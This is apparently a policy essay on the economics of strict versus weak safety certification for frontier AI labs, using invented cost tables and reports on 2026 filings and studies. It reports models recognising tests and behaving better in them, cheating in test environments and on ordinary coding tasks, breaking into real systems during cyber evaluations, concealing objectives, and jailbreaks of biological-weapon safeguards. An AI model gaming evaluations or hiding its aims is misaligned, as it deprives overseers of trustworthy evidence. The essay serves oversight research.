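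Inspection is riskier for an AI lab than for an organic farmer, who loses little if an inspector sees the farm's records. A lab could lose a technical lead worth billions if an examiner leaked its methods or let somebody copy a model. Waiting for certification is expensive too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in three months to reach $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was slow by the company's standards, and he links it to a period when its models compared badly with rivals' in practical use. At that rate, Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion a week. If holding back a new model for a week reduced that week's revenue by 5%, the delay would cost about $65 million, many times the likely cost of even a deep audit.

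Finally, unlike a faulty pacemaker, a faulty AI model could endanger people on another continent. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus that American companies must file before they first sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate." A lab's own expected losses therefore leave out much of the harm that a strict examination could prevent.

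### Models that recognise tests

PIP's staff had to hide industrial silicone before the certifier's announced visits, but an AI model may behave differently during an examination without anyone at the lab planning it, because many models can now tell when somebody is testing them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such ability to nearly the American level within a few months. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) finds that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

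Anthropic used tools that read some of a model's internal states to look for signs that its Mythos 5.2 model recognised when it was being tested. In 43% of audit transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

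A model may behave better or worse in safety tests than in real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and other obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but telling it the test's real purpose moved the score substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose moved the score substantially in the other.

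A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 seems to contradict this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test environment in which the model cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line added, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative, since the work took only a couple of days. They may also be compatible with OpenAI's, because the added line revealed roughly what the test measured as well as that it was a test.

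Fable 5.2 cheated very little in most environments designed to tempt it to cheat, but it cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. A certifier that tested it only with such obvious traps would have overrated it.

A certificate can accurately report how a model behaved in a test and still be poor evidence of how it will behave for customers, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. This is less of a problem when certifiers examine the company, since a model can't easily affect who has access to the server room. That may change, because Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research.

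### Ratings that labs didn't ask for

A lab that refuses certification can't stop outsiders from testing the models it sells. In December 2026 the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public site with reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run them on each new release and publish every result. They found, for example, that single attempts to get help with biological weapons got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time and those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time.

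These ratings make it harder for a lab to benefit from staying silent. They could also reduce what customers will pay for a certificate that covers the same things. But a lab with a poor rating may want a more thorough examiner to show that the rating is misleading, much as factories with middling compliance records were the most likely to seek ISO 14001.

Different tests can give different impressions of the same models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker, says that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Customers who saw only the first result would have no reason to prefer either model.

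Gray Swan also can't examine a model that a lab hasn't released, or find out whether a thief could steal one. A strict certificate would have to justify its price mainly by covering what outsiders can't examine.

### The sum a lab faces

Leaving aside any concern for the public, a lab should submit to an examination if

gains from buyers + legal protection + cheaper insurance + regulatory relief

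are greater than

fees + delay + exposed secrets + (chance of failing × cost of failing).

The table applies this rule to a strict and a weak certificate. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars. Failing either examination costs the lab 200, mostly in lost customers.

| | Strict certificate | Weak certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from buyers | 60 | 40 |
| Legal protection | 30 | 10 |
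| Cheaper insurance | 10 | 5 |
| Regulatory relief | 20 | 10 |
| **Total gains** | **120** | **65** |
| Fees | 10 | 5 |
| Delay | 70 | 30 |
| Exposed secrets | 20 | 5 |
| Risk of failing | 40 (20% of 200) | 10 (5% of 200) |
| **Total costs** | **140** | **50** |
| **Gain or loss** | **−20** | **+15** |

The lab chooses the weak certificate over the strict one, as the sceptics predict, though it isn't trying to deceive anybody. The strict certificate would bring in nearly twice as much as the weak one, but delay alone would use up more than half of what it brings in.

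Now suppose a law or an agreement makes rivals wait just as long, which cuts the cost of delay to 20 for the strict certificate and 10 for the weak one. The lab would then earn 30 from the strict certificate and 35 from the weak one, so it would still prefer the weak one.

If lawmakers instead give legal protection and regulatory relief only to holders of the strict certificate, and rivals don't have to wait, the lab would lose 5 by taking the weak certificate and still lose 20 by taking the strict one, so it takes neither. Only the two changes together make the strict certificate the best choice.

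| | Strict certificate | Weak certificate | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −20 | +15 | Takes the weak one |
| Rivals wait too | +30 | +35 | Takes the weak one |
| Legal and regulatory rewards only for the strict one | −20 | −5 | Takes neither |
| Both changes | +30 | +15 | Takes the strict one |

A careless lab would still choose the weak certificate. If it had a 60% chance of failing the strict examination and a 10% chance of failing the weak one, then with both changes it would lose 50 on the strict certificate and gain 5 on the weak one. Customers could therefore learn something about how careful a lab was from its certificate, but they would have to know the difference between the two. If they valued the weak certificate at 60 as well, a careful lab would earn 35 from it and go back to choosing it.

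### Making rivals wait too

In this example, the strict certificate is worth getting only if delay costs the lab less than 50. The labs evidently worry about the cost of delay. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators whether or not other labs do, but will adopt the rest of its "Pacing the Frontier" proposal only if the whole industry does.

Both leading American labs have also proposed compulsory testing. In June 2026 Anthropic set out a framework under which the largest developers would test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish the results and answer to a government agency with power to act. Khan compares it to aviation regulation, because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, would require the government to evaluate each frontier model before release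 but wouldn't let it block the release. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

A deadline for the examination lets a lab predict what the delay will cost, which makes the examination easier to accept. But it also lets the lab release a barely examined model when the examiners are short of staff.

Rules like these could protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Khan compares audits and evaluations before release to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches when it tries to join the frontier. Anthropic might be able to tolerate a delay that costs $50 million, but the same delay might put a new competitor out of business. Thresholds based on revenue and spending would spare small firms, but a firm would still face the full burden when it crossed them. An American rule would also do little to slow developers in China, so an American lab might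 not believe that its competitors would share the delay.

As of December 2026, no American rule required all frontier developers to wait for an outside examination before releasing a model. The yearly audits that Illinois will require need not delay any particular model's release, and the White House accord doesn't provide for delay either. Competing developers could agree to wait, but that agreement might break antitrust law.

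### Keeping the best rewards for strict certificates

American device law already works roughly this way, but few device makers seem to have had reason to choose premarket approval voluntarily. The reward has to be large as well as exclusive. In the AI example, when rivals also wait, the strict certificate is a better choice than the weak one only if legal protection and regulatory relief together are worth more than $35 million.

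California and Connecticut appear to offer less than that, and California doesn't reserve what it offers for demanding audits. OpenAI's plan does not ask for a blanket safe harbour from liability for severe harms. Khan thinks such liability is what would give the plan's other obligations consequences, though the plan leaves the details to legislators.

Somebody would also have to define what counts as strict. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to carry out California's AI safety law, warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies because AI changes so fast. A legal reward for certification makes this worse, because certified firms would lobby to keep the old standard. Legislators could limit the damage by letting a standard expire after two years unless an agency renewed it, but that would make the reward less certain.

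A lab must also believe that the government will deliver the lighter regulation it promises. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a national security risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but that an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. A lab in this position might put little trust in a promise from the same officials. Protection written into a statute would be more dependable, since courts could enforce it.

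### Letting examiners see secrets safely

METR's work at Anthropic shows that a lab can let outsiders see internal data on its own premises. If such arrangements cut the cost of exposed secrets from 20 to 5, the strict certificate would be worth 15 more to the lab. The weak certificate would be worth at most 5 more, because its examiners see little.

Outside access can help a lab before an examiner has read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

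But the same incidents show how outside testing can go wrong. All four happened in cybersecurity tests that one evaluation partner had built. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions, which is normal in such tests. Strict examiners want to test without safeguards because safeguards can hide what a model can do, but without them an examiner's mistake can be more dangerous than a customer's.

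Government examiners make these mistakes too. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in one of the British AI Security Institute's cyber tests took sustained action against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. A certifier would need similar defences, and a lab could lose weeks waiting for its certifier to finish such repairs.

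Examiners still have no generally accepted security standard to meet, and labs and examiners lack a neutral way to settle disputes over redactions. Khan suggests that developers file a confidential, unredacted version of their safety reports with a regulator, and that someone other than the developer decide disputes over what to withhold. If certification worked this way, the public could check less than under full publication, but a lab could no longer hide bad evidence just by calling it a trade secret.

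### Giving labs time for repairs

If a lab could fix the problems an examiner found before the verdict became public, its chance of failing might fall from 20% to 10%, saving it another $20 million in the example. Together with secure access, this chance to fix problems could even offset the cost of a delay that rivals don't share. If only strict certificates brought legal and regulatory rewards, a strict certificate would earn the lab $15 million, even with delay still costing $70 million. A weak certificate would earn it less than that, even if the examiners saw no secrets and never failed anyone.

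The practice already exists in software security, where researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. OpenAI's quick fixes to its ChatGPT Agent show that labs can work this way too. Fixing flaws before publication also helps the public, since an attacker could use a published flaw in a model's weapons safeguards.

However, a lab could raise its test score without fixing its model. If an examiner reveals exactly which scenario a model failed, the lab can train the model to handle that scenario and little else. The results for Fable 5.2 suggest how a model could appear fixed in the obvious traps while still cheating on ordinary work. So the examiner needs new tests after a repair. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, and a certifier would have to do the same.

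Some faults may have no known repair, and for those a repair period would only delay the bad news. A lab can close a hole in its network in a day, but nobody has a dependable way to remove a model's tendency to deceive. Anthropic's prospectus states that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result."

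As of December 2026, no common rule set how long a lab could keep a finding private or how many times it could try again. A sensible rule would probably send dangerous findings to the government immediately, give the lab a fixed period before publication, and require the final report to list what the lab had to change. Customers could then distinguish a lab that passed easily from one that needed months of fixes, so labs would still have some reason to prepare beforehand.

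### Checking again when models change

Fable 5.1 and 5.2 reacted so differently to the same line about testing that a certificate for one would have been a poor guide to the other. Yet full examinations are too slow to repeat for every release. In the example with both changes, the lab gains $30 million from the strict certificate. If it made four important updates a year and re-examining each one caused another $10 million of delay, it would lose $10 million instead.

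A certifier could run quick automatic tests after small updates and save the full examination for large ones. Gray Swan shows that one organisation can run the same tests on many developers' models and publish the results soon after release. These tests are likely to miss changes inside the company. Somebody also has to decide which updates count as large, and a lab would be tempted to split a big change into several small ones. The certifier might find it hard to object if the lab was its main client.

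Checking how AI systems behave in real use would help with the problem of systems recognising when they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has begun to track the gap between how its agents behave in tests and in real work. If examiners could see a sample of this evidence from every lab, they could withdraw a certificate when behaviour in use was worse than in the tests. But customers may not want strangers reading their conversations, and a lab that chose the sample could leave out the worst cases. The examiner would probably have to select the records, remove personal details and work inside the lab's systems.

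Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Brundage and colleagues proposed that certificates lapse automatically after a material change, but no widely accepted certificate for frontier labs does this yet.

### Would selling shares change the sum?

A company that is selling shares has more reason to check its safety claims, because investors can sue if it misleads them about something important. Filing a prospectus doesn't certify those claims. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus." An outside examiner can help check the claims, although the examiner's report could also help investors who sue.

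Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that a severe incident could bring liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). This suggests that legal protection would be valuable to the company. However, a state law that protected certified labs from injury claims wouldn't cover shareholders' claims that the prospectus had misled them.

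Selling shares could also make failure more expensive, because the share price might fall. If that raised the cost of failing from 200 to 300, both changes together would leave the strict certificate earning only 10, the same as the weak one. Investors might offset this by paying more for shares in a lab with a strict certificate, but there is no good evidence yet of how much they would pay.

Delay is harder to predict. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may hold back or cancel a model that needs more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position. Shareholders who bought after such a warning would find it harder to complain that the company had hidden the risk. But they could still sell if a rival pulled ahead, and employees who own shares would notice if the price fell.

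Anthropic's structure gives its leaders some freedom to ignore this pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of others the company affects. A trust with no financial stake generally chooses most of the board. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, although Mowshowitz notes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also reports that the company had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford the $20 million loss on the strict certificate in the first example if its leaders thought the safety benefits were worth it. Outside shareholders would have difficulty stopping them, or forcing reluctant leaders to accept an examination.

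Securities law is designed to protect investors. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to the rest of the public, and proposes a second prospectus written for them.
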